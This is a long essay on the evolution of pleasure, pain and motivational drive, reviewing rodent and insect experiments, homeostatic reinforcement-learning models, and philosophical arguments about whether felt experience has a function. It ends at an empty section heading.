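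Female rats may find mating more rewarding when they control its pace. *Being friendly* reviews experiments in which females that could approach and leave the male as they liked came to prefer the compartment linked with mating, while females that mated for an hour without this control did not. In a direct comparison, females preferred paced mating to a small dose of morphine. But *Modeling Human Sexual Motivation in Rodents* cites studies in which females formed a preference even though they couldn't get away from the male, so control may strengthen the reward without being necessary for it.

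It is uncertain whether any of this resembles human sexual pleasure. In *Do rats have orgasms?*, Pfaus, Scardochio and colleagues (2016) argue that rats have something like orgasms, citing muscle contractions, changes in behaviour immediately afterwards, and lasting preferences for places and partners. Naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, prevents rats from learning to prefer a place where they have mated, and it dulls the pleasure of orgasm in men. This is decent evidence for a shared mechanism. Other researchers think the word "orgasm" adds nothing to explaining rats' behaviour.

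Sexual motivation also changes with the animal's state, though not because of a shortage. After about six to ten ejaculations, a male rat can't copulate fully again for three or four days. A female begins to fight males off once she has had enough stimulation. By then, further mating would presumably add little to her chance of becoming pregnant.

### Getting the pleasure without the benefit

An animal can sometimes get the pleasure of food or sex without the energy or offspring that usually follows, because the pleasure rewards the taste or the act itself. *Drosophila Corazonin Neurons as a Hub for Regulating Growth, Stress Responses* describes male fruit flies in which light switched on the nerve cells that trigger ejaculation. The males sought out the lit area, although there was no female in it, and came to prefer a smell they had encountered with the light.

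People don't need special lighting. Moncoucy and colleagues give masturbation as an example of a pleasure that has come loose from the benefit it evolved to signal. Contraception separates them more thoroughly, since a couple can have frequent and enjoyable sex for forty years and have no children. If evolution had given people a desire for descendants as such, and no other reason to have sex, few would use it. (Many people do want children as well, but that desire evidently doesn't control the pleasure of sex.)

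The pleasure of food can be partly or completely separated from its usefulness. Sugar still provides the energy that sweetness signals, but many people already have far too much energy. Artificial sweeteners provide the taste with almost none of the energy. Cabanac argues that sweeteners don't count against the link between pleasure and usefulness, because chemists broke a connection between sweetness and energy that held in nature. His argument is fair and, unlike many appeals to a changed environment, has good independent support, since we know when people began making sweeteners.

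His defence of drugs is weaker. He suggests that an addict's pleasure is useful in the short term because it relieves the misery of withdrawal. But the drug caused that misery, and if relieving any displeasure counts as useful, every pleasure that does so is useful by definition. A more natural account is that the drug produces pleasure without the benefit that pleasure usually signals. Opioids such as heroin act on the same receptors that appear to produce the euphoria of orgasm, and Pfaus and colleagues note that some users describe the rush in sexual terms.

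In Berridge and Robinson's theory, addiction mainly increases wanting, so a person can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. If so, the craving is a worse guide than the pleasure, since it no longer tracks the person's enjoyment or their fitness. Insects can also develop strong drug-seeking. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* reports that fruit flies trained to associate a smell with alcohol will cross an electric shock to reach the smell. They avoid it half an hour after the training and start to prefer it only about 12 hours later.

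The most direct way to get the signal alone is to put a wire into the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current into certain parts of their brains. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. Some of the rats spent so much of the session on the stimulation that they starved. Pressing a lever is evidence of wanting, but not necessarily of the ecstasy people often attribute to such rats, because an animal can want something that it doesn't much like.

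Alliesthesia may explain why the current was so much more dangerous than a tasty food. Food loses its appeal as a rat gets full, but the current never filled the rat's stomach, so fullness never reduced its appeal. Sugar is an intermediate case because it does make people full, but fullness mostly reflects the last few hours of eating, while the harm from too much sugar builds up over years.

Moncoucy and colleagues compare such cases to Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. If a school judges teachers only by test scores, for example, some will teach nothing but the test. The comparison fits pleasure well, except that animals had always made pleasure their target, even when pursuing it served them well. Pursuing it stopped serving them when they could get it without food or offspring. A signal that only approximates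 fitness can work for millions of years if every available way to get the pleasure involves something useful, and then fail within one lifetime when a shortcut appears.

Selection can remove a shortcut only if individuals who take it leave fewer descendants than those who don't. With contraception, selection would favour people who want children for their own sake, to the extent that this desire is heritable. But even the dislike of the poisonous berry took about nine generations to spread to half the population, and the contraceptive pill has been on sale for fewer than three human generations.

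## How do hunger, thirst and the need for safety fit in?

An animal that felt the same ache whatever it lacked would know something was wrong but not what. With five possible remedies and no way to choose among them, it would need three tries on average to find the right one, and a wrong try might take all day or lead it past a predator. The rats that suddenly went for the salt lever, while treating the sugar lever as before, were evidently guided by something more specific than a general ache.

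Specific signals aren't enough on their own either, because the animal still has to weigh its needs against each other.

### Drive and reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula that does both jobs. They treat the body as a set of quantities, such as blood sugar, water and temperature, each with an ideal level. "Drive" is the body's overall distance from those ideals, and the reward for an action is the fall in drive that it brings:

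reward = drive before − drive after.

One simple way to measure the distance is to square each gap and add up the squares. Suppose an animal is 6 units short of water and 2 units short of energy. Its drive is 6² + 2² = 40. A unit of water would lower the drive to 5² + 2² = 29, a reward of 11. A unit of food would lower it to 6² + 1² = 37, a reward of only 3, so the animal should drink.

The next three units of water earn 9, 7 and 5. By then the animal is 2 units short of both water and energy, and food is worth as much to it as water. If it kept drinking past the ideal level, the first extra unit would earn −1.

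An animal that was 2 units short of water and 6 units short of energy would also have a drive of 40, but it should eat. So an animal can't choose what to do from the total alone. It also has to register each gap separately and know which ones an action will close.

The idea that reward is a fall in drive comes from the American psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers later came to doubt it, partly because food injected straight into a vein isn't rewarding, even though it reduces the need for food. Keramati and Gutkin answer that an animal estimates the fall in drive from the taste, smell and feel of food in the mouth, long before digesting it. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then made the green key useless and introduced a yellow one. Animals that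 got water in the mouth for pecking the yellow key soon switched to it, but those that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach never did.

If that is right, taste stands in for a change in the body, much as that change stands in for fitness. This also explains why saccharin is rewarding, since saccharin tastes like something that would close the energy gap. To explain why animals overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the reward that is unrelated to need. With a bonus of 4 per unit, an animal already at its ideal energy level gets a reward of −1 + 4 = 3 for the next unit and −3 + 4 = 1 for the one after, so it eats two units too many. This describes overeating well enough but doesn't explain where the bonus comes from.

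### Needs that interfere with each other

With the sum of squares, a unit of food gives this animal a reward of 3 whether or not it is thirsty. But real needs often interfere with each other. Keramati and Gutkin mention that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour (though not always, as the starving male rats showed) and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

Their general formula allows for this. It raises each gap to the power *n*, adds up the results and takes the *m*th root, where *n* is larger than *m* and both are larger than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, if an animal is 2 units short of energy and not thirsty, a unit of food lowers the drive from 4 to 1 and earns 3, as before. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, food becomes almost worthless to it, because the same unit lowers the drive only from about 36.2 to 36.0 and earns 0.2, while a unit of water earns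 10.9.

The formula also makes an animal cautious. With the sum of squares, an animal that is 6 units short of water gets a reward of 27 from a guaranteed 3 units. A coin toss between 6 units and nothing gives a reward of 36 or 0, which averages 18, so the animal should take the guaranteed 3 units. Keramati and Gutkin think this caution is useful because large deviations, even rare ones, may be fatal.

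Choosing the certain 3 units over the coin toss makes sense for an animal in no immediate danger. But suppose a small bird is 6 units short of energy at dusk and will freeze overnight unless it finds at least 5. It will die if it takes the certain 3 units, while the coin toss gives it an even chance of surviving. Drive, measured this way, is a poor stand-in for survival here because the bird's chance of dying doesn't rise smoothly with its energy shortfall. A steeper formula wouldn't help, since it would make the bird even more cautious.

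### When seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its ideal state, provided it discounts the future, which means valuing a later reward less than an earlier one of the same size.

Two hypothetical animals both start with a drive of 40 and end at 4. One drinks at once, gets a reward of 36 and stays at 4. The other lets its drive rise to 60 and then 80 before it drinks, and gets rewards of −20, −20 and +76. Without discounting, both total 36, although the second animal has come much closer to dying. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, the first animal's total is still 36, but the second's is −20 − 18 + 61.6, or about 23.6.

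The general argument is short when time passes in steps. Call the drive at step *t* *D*ₜ, and let *γ* be the fraction of a reward's value that survives one step of delay. The discounted total of all rewards is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + *γ*(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + *γ*²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + … = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …).

The animal can't change *D*₀, the drive it starts with. So when *γ* is below 1, it can raise its total only by lowering the last bracket, the discounted sum of all its later drives. When *γ* is 1, every drive between the beginning and the end cancels out, so the route doesn't affect the total.

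This is one reason for animals to be impatient. Another is that an animal may die before a late reward arrives. The result holds only if the animal's estimates are right on average. For example, an animal that eats only saccharin could starve despite collecting a lot of estimated reward.

### Neurons that mice try to switch off

The formula describes something a brain might compute. Some of the best evidence on whether any brain does comes from experiments in which researchers make particular nerve cells in a mouse sensitive to light, then switch those cells on or off through an optical fibre.

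Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, studied AgRP neurons, which become active when a mouse is starving and make it eat. The mice avoided activation of these cells, which they shouldn't do if the cells only made food more attractive. They also came to prefer flavours and places associated with a fall in the cells' activity, and they avoided activation of a separate set of cells that makes mice drink.

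In *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive*, Allen, DeNardo and colleagues kept mice without water for 48 hours and permanently labelled the cells that were active in one small region of the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control the body's internal state. Later, when the mice had drunk as much as they wanted, the researchers switched the labelled cells on with light. The mice began drinking almost immediately and stopped when the light went off. They also pressed a lever for water, and did so more often when the light pulses came faster. They didn't just lick or gnaw at whatever was nearby, so the activity made them seek water in particular.

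The researchers then left the light on, but each lever press turned it off for 20 seconds. Mice learned to press vigorously and kept pressing for a whole half-hour session. In other tests they avoided the part of a box where the light came on. So a single group of cells produced both a specific urge to drink and a state that the mice worked to end.

Recordings from thirsty mice fit the idea of a falling drive quite well. The cells' activity dropped within about a minute when a mouse drank freely, more slowly when it had to press a lever for each sip, and more slowly still when it had to press six times. Licking an empty bottle did not change the activity. In Medical Xpress' *Research uncovers the neurons that drive thirst* (2017), Allen sums this up by saying that animals drink to "feel less bad". Mice work to reduce the activity, so the "less bad" part is well supported in that sense, but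 this doesn't show whether they feel it.

Hunger may be more complicated than thirst. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* attributes thirst mainly to the removal of something unpleasant. But AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, become less active as soon as a mouse detects food, before it has eaten anything. If a mouse ate only to reduce their activity, it would have little reason to take the first bite. In experiments reported in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers activated these neurons for a while before offering food. The mice came to prefer the foods that followed, and after a single trial they would overeat one of them. Activity in these neurons therefore seems to have a lasting effect that makes food more rewarding, which fits the way hunger improves a flavour.

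In a related experiment, researchers activated a pathway that makes mice feel full, or at least stop eating. According to *Appetite controlled by a cholecystokinin nucleus of the solitary tract to hypothalamus*, well-fed mice showed no preference for the place where the pathway was activated, but hungry mice with no food available sought it out. The formula predicts this, since a signal of fullness can reduce hunger only in an animal that is hungry. The result doesn't show whether the mice were escaping something bad or seeking something good, and for a need that an animal can satisfy, there may be no difference between the two.

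### Hunger can turn pain down

If an injured animal is also starving, the need for food competes with the need to rest. In *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain by a Competing Need*, Alhadeff, Su and colleagues (2018) examined this conflict in mice. One of their tests used formalin, an irritant that causes a brief burst of pain when injected into a paw, followed some minutes later by a longer period of pain from inflammation. Mice that had gone without food for a day responded normally to the brief pain, but licked the paw much less during the longer period.

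Switching on AgRP neurons in mice that weren't hungry also reduced the inflammatory pain. These neurons branch to many parts of the brain, so the researchers tested the branches one at a time. They found that the branch responsible for reducing the pain runs to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay for danger signals. Activating that branch alone reduced the pain about as much as real hunger or a painkiller did.

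It makes sense that hunger spares brief pain. A starving mouse that touches something hot still needs to pull away, and doing so hardly delays its search for food. Lasting pain makes an animal rest, sometimes for days. Suppose a day's rest gains an injured mouse 2 units of fitness, while a day without foraging loses it 0.5 units if it is well fed and 10 if it is starving. The well-fed mouse should rest and the starving one should forage, even if their wounds are identical. The fact that hunger reduces lasting pain is therefore good evidence that such pain depends on more than damage, and that it changes in the direction we would expect from this trade-off.

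A follow-up study, *A parabrachial hub for need-state control of enduring pain* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), identified the brainstem cells involved. They carry the Y1 receptor for neuropeptide Y, a chemical that hunger neurons release. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, the cells keep firing after an injury for as long as the pain lasts. Hunger, thirst and fear all reduce lasting pain, and neuropeptide Y reaches these cells from several sources. The team found the cells scattered among many cell types, though it had expected them to form one or two groups.

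Pain can also override hunger. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* describes a different set of cells in the same relay. When researchers activated these cells in mice that had fasted overnight, the mice ate less. They started fewer bouts of eating, but each bout lasted as long as usual, which suggests that the cells reduced the urge to seek food rather than the ability to eat it.

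### Why safety is different

Thirst can follow a quantity that the body already measures, but an approaching lion doesn't run down any bodily store, so fear has to be a prediction based on cues such as a shape, a smell or a sudden silence. An animal also can't store safety the way a bear puts on fat in autumn to live on in winter. A rabbit that has been safe all day is no harder to catch that night.

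Bodily needs also involve some prediction. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day after the same cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals had begun to warm themselves when the cue came. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A mouse that runs from a rustle usually doesn't find out whether there was an owl, but these animals' bodies soon measured the error in the prediction, and the response weakened over the next few days.

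Mistakes are also harder to survive. Keramati and Gutkin simulated learners that started with no information about which bodily states were dangerous. Each could move its internal state up or down by one unit at a time, and was punished for each step away from the ideal. One learner, which started 30 units from the ideal, never went more than 40 units from it in a million steps. Among 100,000 others, none went more than 61 units away in 1,500 steps. They learned to avoid the fatal region without ever visiting it, which is what a stand-in for death should make possible. But this worked because the learners could take a small step in the wrong direction and come back, and an animal can't learn about a lion's bite in small, reversible steps.

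Animals inherit some of their fears. Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister (2013) showed laboratory mice a dark disc that grew quickly overhead, like a bird diving at them. The mice fled to a shelter or froze, without any training. In 1970 the American psychologist Robert Bolles argued that an animal's first defences must be inborn, because a wild animal that needed several attacks to learn how to respond would die before it learned. He noted that rats have great trouble learning to press a lever to prevent shocks, but easily learn to run away from a place where they get them, because running is one of their natural defences.

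Animals still have to learn much of what to fear, since the signs of danger vary from place to place. If a tone comes just before an electric shock a few times, a rat will freeze when it hears the tone. The shock plays a role similar to that of the nausea in the berry example. The rat inherits its aversion to the shock and its tendency to freeze, and learns which event should trigger the freezing.

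### Relief and signs of safety

The end of a danger can be rewarding in itself. In 2004 Hiromu Tanimoto, Martin Heisenberg and Bertram Gerber gave fruit flies a smell either shortly before or shortly after an electric shock. Flies that had met the smell before the shock later avoided it, but flies that had met it afterwards approached it. In terms of drive, a smell that followed the shock coincided with a fall in drive.

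We could perhaps treat danger as another gap in the formula. Relief could then be a reward without encouraging an animal to seek danger, because the fear that came first would count as a loss. This would fix the problem with the robot in Schubert's notes, which enjoyed narrow escapes and would therefore look for danger. Suppose the sight of a lion raises an animal's drive by 100, and reaching a tree lowers it by 100. An animal that sought out lions for the pleasure of escaping would lose 100 before it gained 100. If the delay reduced the gain by a tenth, the animal would end up 10 worse off.

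The animal can misjudge this gap because it has to estimate it for itself. Looking away doesn't reduce a shortage of water, but the simulated prey could end their fear by turning their backs on a predator that was still there. To protect the animal, fear therefore has to continue after the danger is out of sight, until the animal has some evidence that the danger has gone.

Signs of safety provide that evidence. In an experiment by the psychologist Martin Seligman (1968), hungry rats pressed a lever for food while they received occasional shocks. For some rats, a signal came before every shock. They stopped pressing during the signal but in time resumed when it was off, because its absence meant that no shock was coming. Other rats got the same number of shocks with no useful warning. They stopped pressing altogether, and most developed stomach ulcers. Since both groups got the same shocks,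 the damage came from never knowing when they were safe. A wild animal in that position would also miss meals, so recognizing safety is useful in itself.

Fear and hunger often compete. Mice that have fasted for 24 hours normally head straight for food. *Defensive Behaviors Driven by a Hypothalamic-Ventral Midbrain Circuit* reports that they spent much less time near the food, and ate less of it, if going there switched on a pathway involved in defence. *Identification of a neurocircuit underlying regulation of feeding by stress-related emotional responses* found that activating a related pathway with longer pulses of light produced stronger avoidance and less eating, so the conflict seems to be a matter of degree. Pauli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Parabrachial Ntsr1 neurons modulate food intake and anxiety*, found brainstem cells that both reduce feeding and increase anxiety. These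 cells respond to unpleasant events, and the researchers suggest that they keep mice from eating in risky places.

All this fits badly with a fixed order of needs. The psychologist Abraham Maslow (1943) ranked food and water first and safety second, though he allowed exceptions. For a mouse, the order has to depend on how hungry it is and how close the danger seems.

### Fear against pain

Fear and pain are both unpleasant, and both protect the body. But in *A Perceptual-Defensive-Recuperative Model of Fear and Pain*, Bolles and Michael Fanselow (1980) argued that the two work against each other, rather than adding up as a single bad signal would. Fear makes an animal defend itself by freezing, fleeing or fighting. Pain makes it recuperate by resting and looking after the wound. It can't do both at once, and an animal that stops to lick its leg in front of a predator may be killed. Bolles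 and Fanselow therefore proposed that fear suppresses pain until the danger has passed.

Fanselow and a colleague tested this in 1982 by injecting formalin into rats' paws. Rats usually lick and lift the sore paw. When the researchers put them in a box where they had earlier received shocks, the rats froze and largely stopped tending the paw, although no shock came. A drug that blocks opioid receptors weakened this effect, so the rats' own opioids had apparently reduced the pain. Freezing alone doesn't explain why they licked less. Goldstein found that fear also reduces lasting pain through neuropeptide Y, which suggests that the brain has more than one way of doing this.

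The theory also helps explain why a rat often jumps and runs during a shock and freezes only afterwards. In Bolles and Fanselow's account, the rat freezes because it fears another shock, not because the last one hurt.

### One signal that divided, or several that met?

Animals have both specific needs and some way of comparing them, and accounts differ on how this came about. In one account, the first feelings were simply good or bad, and natural selection later divided them into hunger, thirst, fear and other specific feelings. In another, the needs were separate from the start, and brains later developed a way of weighing them against each other.

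In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued for a small number of separate, inherited emotional systems, including ones for fear, rage, lust and play. His main evidence was that electrically stimulating different places deep in the brains of many kinds of mammal produced different, organised kinds of behaviour, and that the animals would work to start or stop the stimulation. The physiologist Derek Denton made a similar case for what he called the primordial emotions, such as thirst, hunger for air and hunger for salt. Each comes with a powerful urge to do one particular thing. He thought these were the first feelings to evolve.

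The mouse experiments support the idea of separate systems, at least for detecting a need and starting the right response. Allen and colleagues also put some of their mice in a room at 37°C for four hours. The cells that responded to warmth lay among the thirst cells in the same tiny region but were distinct from them. An older experiment, by John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966), suggests that animals also learn about different kinds of harm separately. Rats drank flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded, and then either fell ill or got a shock. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise. The rats that had been shocked did the opposite. If both groups had learned only from the same general badness, they should have avoided the same things.

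There is also evidence for general signals. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review, describes one group of cells in the parabrachial nucleus as a general alarm that responds to many kinds of threat, including painful ones. Some cells carry a mixture of general and specific signals. In *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters*, researchers gave hungry mice two foods that they liked about equally. Of the cells recorded in one part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, 42 percent responded to the foods. Some responded more to one food than the other, so they were registering more than value. The cells were also registering more than taste, because the responses shrank a great deal once the mice were full.

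None of this shows whether a general alarm or the separate signals came first. A general alarm could be left over from the original signal, or it could have developed later where separate signals meet. The thirst cells, for example, share several active genes with the warmth cells beside them. This might be because both descend from a single kind of cell that once did a more general job, but it might equally be because cells in the same region tend to resemble each other.

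Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use the example of a bacterium that regulates its water balance, temperature and acidity and also swims towards food. The bacterium does this without a nervous system, so separate regulation is almost certainly older than any brain. That favours separate systems, but not decisively, because regulation need not involve anything good or bad for the bacterium. The first nervous systems could still have added one general signal on top of many old regulators.

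In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) gives two warnings about the evolution of consciousness that also apply here. First, she warns against assuming that evolution moves steadily from simple forms to sophisticated ones. That assumption makes the idea that one vague feeling came first and many refined feelings came later sound more natural than it is. Second, she warns that an evolutionary explanation depends on what we count as a single trait. It makes sense to ask when the unpleasantness of thirst and the unpleasantness of hunger divided only if they are one trait in two settings, rather than two traits that merely resemble each other.

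An animal has to choose between its needs when they call for incompatible actions. David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in *The behavioural final common path* (1975) that the brain must therefore, at some stage, compare all the competing tendencies on a common scale. Cabanac thought pleasure was that scale. The philosopher Walter Veit goes further and suggests that feeling itself evolved to provide such a scale, because animals with many needs and possible actions faced more trade-offs than reflexes could handle.

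Animals do have to choose, but this doesn't prove that the brain has a common scale. An observer can describe any animal that chooses consistently as maximising a single quantity, even if nothing in its brain corresponds to that quantity. Hunger neurons, for example, seem to reduce lasting pain directly, which is more like one signal suppressing another than a comparison of the two. And when people put prices on pain, the prices shift with the other offers they have seen, so a common scale, if there is one, isn't very steady.

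Hamidi and Deacon accept that a formula like Keramati and Gutkin's can combine many needs into one number, but they have a different objection. Bodily quantities have lethal limits, so they think a need is often more like a minimum to meet than a total to increase. Suppose an animal has to gather as much food as it can while keeping its average risk of death to 1 percent a day. A day in the meadow yields 10 units of food at a risk of 2 percent, and a day in the burrow yields nothing at no risk. The animal does best by going to the meadow on half its days. No single daily score can make that mixture better than both going every day and never going, because the animal would score at least as well by spending every day in whichever place scores higher.

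The reasoning is sound, but animals probably don't have fixed budgets for risk. As with the rabbit and its clover, the danger worth accepting depends on how much food is available and how hungry the animal is, and a single number can account for both. Hamidi and Deacon's other evidence is more persuasive. They cite research which found that the body has several independent reward pathways that feed into the dopamine system. They also cite simulations in which learners made up of several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than learners with a single reward.

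Separate detectors and separate remedies therefore seem well established, and a stage at which needs affect one another seems nearly as well established. It is still unclear whether that stage uses one scale and whether a general feeling came before the specific ones. Animals with very simple nervous systems, such as jellyfish, are probably the most useful for answering these questions. If one of them sought food when hungry and withdrew from harm, but never tolerated more harm as it got hungrier, that would suggest that separate needs can exist before any way of trading them off. If a food shortage and a wound produced the same internal state and the same response, the idea that a single signal later divided would be much more plausible than it is now.

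## Does the signal have to be felt?

A jellyfish that put up with more harm as it got hungrier would be trading one need against another, but it might not feel anything. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function penalises danger. The car can learn to drive safely without being afraid. Teaching material from the Open University makes a similar point about a robot called Cog, whose builders could program it to take avoiding action without giving it feelings.

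The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the same might be true of people. *Phenomenal consciousness* quotes his remark that consciousness "seems to be among the chronically unemployed", because as far as anybody knows, our minds could do everything just as well without it. So showing that the signal is useful doesn't show that the feeling is. Nausea might keep an animal away from poisonous berries because of what happens in its brain, while the sick feeling contributes nothing.

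Zietsch (2024) raises another difficulty in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*. A burn can hurt at the right moment only if the nervous system already treats burns as harmful, so the pain can't give the organism new information about harm. The feeling might still be useful if it made the information available to more of the brain, but that would leave unexplained why sharing information should feel like anything.

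### Why burning isn't a delight

In 1890 the American psychologist William James gave the best-known argument that feelings must have effects. He was arguing against epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces feelings but feelings have no effect on the brain or anything else.

Like Spencer, James started from the observation that harmful things mostly hurt and useful things mostly please. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this. *The social origins of consciousness* quotes James as saying that an animal that enjoyed suffocating would keep its head under water and "enjoy a longevity of four or five minutes". But if feelings don't affect behaviour, the same animal would come up for air however much it enjoyed suffocating, and selection would never correct the mismatch. The match between feeling and benefit would then be a coincidence, which James thought far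 too unlikely.

Zietsch estimates how unlikely the coincidence would be. He lists thirteen situations, from looking over a cliff edge to winning a public contest, and supposes that each was equally likely to feel pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. The chance that all thirteen would feel the way they should is then (1/3)^13, or about 1 in 1.6 million.

He calls this a crude illustration, and it does exaggerate, because it treats the thirteen feelings as independent. Hunger, burns and fear may all draw on one general kind of unpleasantness in the brain, and the pleasures on one general kind of pleasantness. In that case there are only two matches to explain, and the chance of getting both right is 1 in 9. That would still be lucky, but it would be a weak reason to change one's view of the mind. How impressive James's coincidence is therefore depends partly on whether there is a general signal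 of good and bad, which is uncertain.

### Feelings as by-products

Epiphenomenalists can reply that the match between pain and harm is a by-product of natural selection, not luck. Selection produces many useless features because they come along with useful ones. Men's nipples, for example, do nothing, but they develop because women's nipples feed infants. A brain state that makes an animal avoid fire is useful. If that brain state always brings pain with it, selection for the brain state will match pain to fire, even though the pain does nothing.

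This explains how a useless feeling could evolve and persist, but not why the brain state that makes an animal avoid fire should bring pain instead of delight or the experience of seeing green. The sound of a heartbeat is also a by-product, and physics can explain why it is a thud instead of a whistle, but nobody has a comparable explanation for pain.

James was asking how things feel, so redefining "pleasure" doesn't answer his question. Zietsch describes a suggestion by the philosopher Robinson that "pleasure" means whatever feeling accompanies the brain events that make us continue or repeat something. On that definition, useful things could hardly fail to be pleasant. But if eating had felt the way a burn actually feels, it would have hurt even if we called the feeling "pleasure".

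James's own explanation has the same gap, as Zietsch argues at length, following the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Hedda Hassel Mørch among others. Suppose that feelings do affect behaviour, and imagine two kinds of creature. Both pull away from fire, but one does so because fire causes it agony and the other because fire causes it delight. Both escape burns equally well, so natural selection wouldn't favour the creature in agony. So besides assuming that feelings affect behaviour, James has to assume that pain drives creatures away because of how it feels, and that delight couldn't do the same.

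The same gap appears if a pain simply is a brain state, as many philosophers believe. The pain then has all the effects of the brain state, and selection can favour it. But nothing in evolutionary theory implies that this brain state, of all brain states, should be the one that feels bad. (A defender could answer that this is like asking why water is H₂O. If two things are identical, there may be no further reason why.)

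### Does pain repel by its nature?

Mørch accepts the assumption that James needs. She holds that pain makes creatures try to avoid it because of how it feels, and that anything that didn't do this wouldn't be pain. She asks us to imagine Maya, a girl who could not feel pain until doctors cured her. Soon afterwards, Maya steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know at once, without any further experience, that this feeling will always make people try to get away from it. If so, we don't learn the link between pain and avoidance from repeated injuries, and selection could have used it.

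Zietsch objects that we may be imagining how awful it would be to have a nail through the foot, rather than the pain alone. Even if we try to think only of the pain, we can't forget a lifetime in which pain and injury went together. He also reports that he often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, up to the point where he would damage the tissue. Finally, he asks what pain is supposed to compel. Someone with a headache might take a pill, drink some water or think about something else. Pain can't compel all of these, and no single one would suit a stubbed toe.

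The cheek-biting objection is weaker than it looks. Patients with pain asymbolia seem to have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness, so Mørch could say that only the unpleasantness repels. Zietsch's gentle bites would then produce only the sensation. But this answer makes her claim less informative, since it is hardly surprising that people try to avoid what they find unpleasant. She has to say what unpleasantness is without mentioning avoidance, which is difficult.

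Zietsch proposes that we learn which sensations are bad. An animal that repeatedly sees a red light just before a shock comes to avoid the light. In the same way, he suggests, a baby has a certain sensation whenever something injures it, and comes to treat the sensation itself as bad. Colours don't reliably accompany harm or benefit, so they stay fairly neutral. To illustrate, he suggests pressing a fingernail into your palm and then imagining the same sensation, without any obvious cause, in your eyeball. It would be far more unpleasant there because of what you would take it to mean.

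This ingenious idea removes the coincidence, since each person would match their own feelings to harms and benefits. But it assumes that the brain already treats injuries as bad before any sensation has become unpleasant. On this account, the inherited, unfelt evaluation stands in for fitness, and felt unpleasantness comes later. Newborn babies are also a problem, because they cry at an injection when they have had very little chance to learn. The best evidence would come from real people who, like Maya, first felt pain as adults. If they found it interesting for a while and only later unpleasant, Zietsch would have a strong case.

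### Pain as an entry fee

Other researchers have looked for a job that only pain could do. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman argue that pain must do more than pass on information about damage, because a brain could use that information without any hurting. They propose that pain is a penalty that keeps competing plans from being misrepresented.

The idea comes from the study of animal signals. Chicks in a nest call for food, and calling uses energy, so it is worthwhile mainly for a chick that badly needs the food. If calling used no energy, every chick would call as loudly as it could, and the parent couldn't tell which was hungriest. A peacock's tail may work in a similar way, since only a healthy male can bear such a burden.

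Kolodny and colleagues apply this to a kind of learning program called an actor-critic system. The "actors" are possible plans, such as pushing further into a bramble bush to reach some blackberries or pulling back. The "critic" evaluates the results. In their version, each plan also has an account that reflects how far its past confidence was justified. A plan has to pay a fee in advance to compete for control of the body. The fee is the same for every plan, and the researchers identify it with pain.

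Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan starts with 10 points, loses 2 each time it takes control, and gains 4 if it succeeds. A plan that succeeds three times in four gains 3 − 2 = 1 point per attempt on average. One that succeeds one time in four averages 1 − 2 = −1, so after about ten attempts it has too few points to take control again. Plans whose chances of success are overestimated gradually lose their influence, while a plan with a good record can continue through the thorns.

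The proposal fits well with the sensible idea that a good plan should be able to continue despite pain, but it is hard to see why the burden a plan must bear to continue should hurt. A peacock's tail uses energy and puts him in danger, but it doesn't have to ache. Kolodny and colleagues raise this question and answer that they don't aim to argue for a link between the function and the feeling. They favour a theory on which experience consists of certain patterns in how a system's activity changes over time. If that theory is right, bearing the burden might feel like something, but the theory, rather than the burden, would explain the feeling.

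Kolodny and colleagues also concede that pain isn't necessarily better than wiring the critic to suppress plans that go wrong. They suggest that animals may at first have controlled their behaviour without felt pain. Once felt pain evolved, the change may have been irreversible, just as a brood of chicks may be unable to stop begging even though silence would save them all energy. Much pain also has no obvious connection with competing plans. A broken leg hurts someone who is lying still and doesn't intend to move. They suggest that pain later spread to cover all tissue damage, but in that case their proposal doesn't directly explain the most familiar pains.

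The proposal could be tested in brains and in artificial learners. Loops of nerve cells connect the outer part of the brain with deeper regions called the basal ganglia, and in mice these loops pass through about 50 areas. If the loops correspond to competing plans, researchers should find a record of each plan's reserves there, separate from the brain's reward signals, and pain should reduce those reserves. Adding a similar deduction to an artificial learner should also improve its performance. Kolodny and colleagues left both tests for later work. Even if both succeeded, they would show only that the deduction is useful, not that it has to be felt, because an artificial learner could make it by subtracting one number from another.

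### Learning without limits

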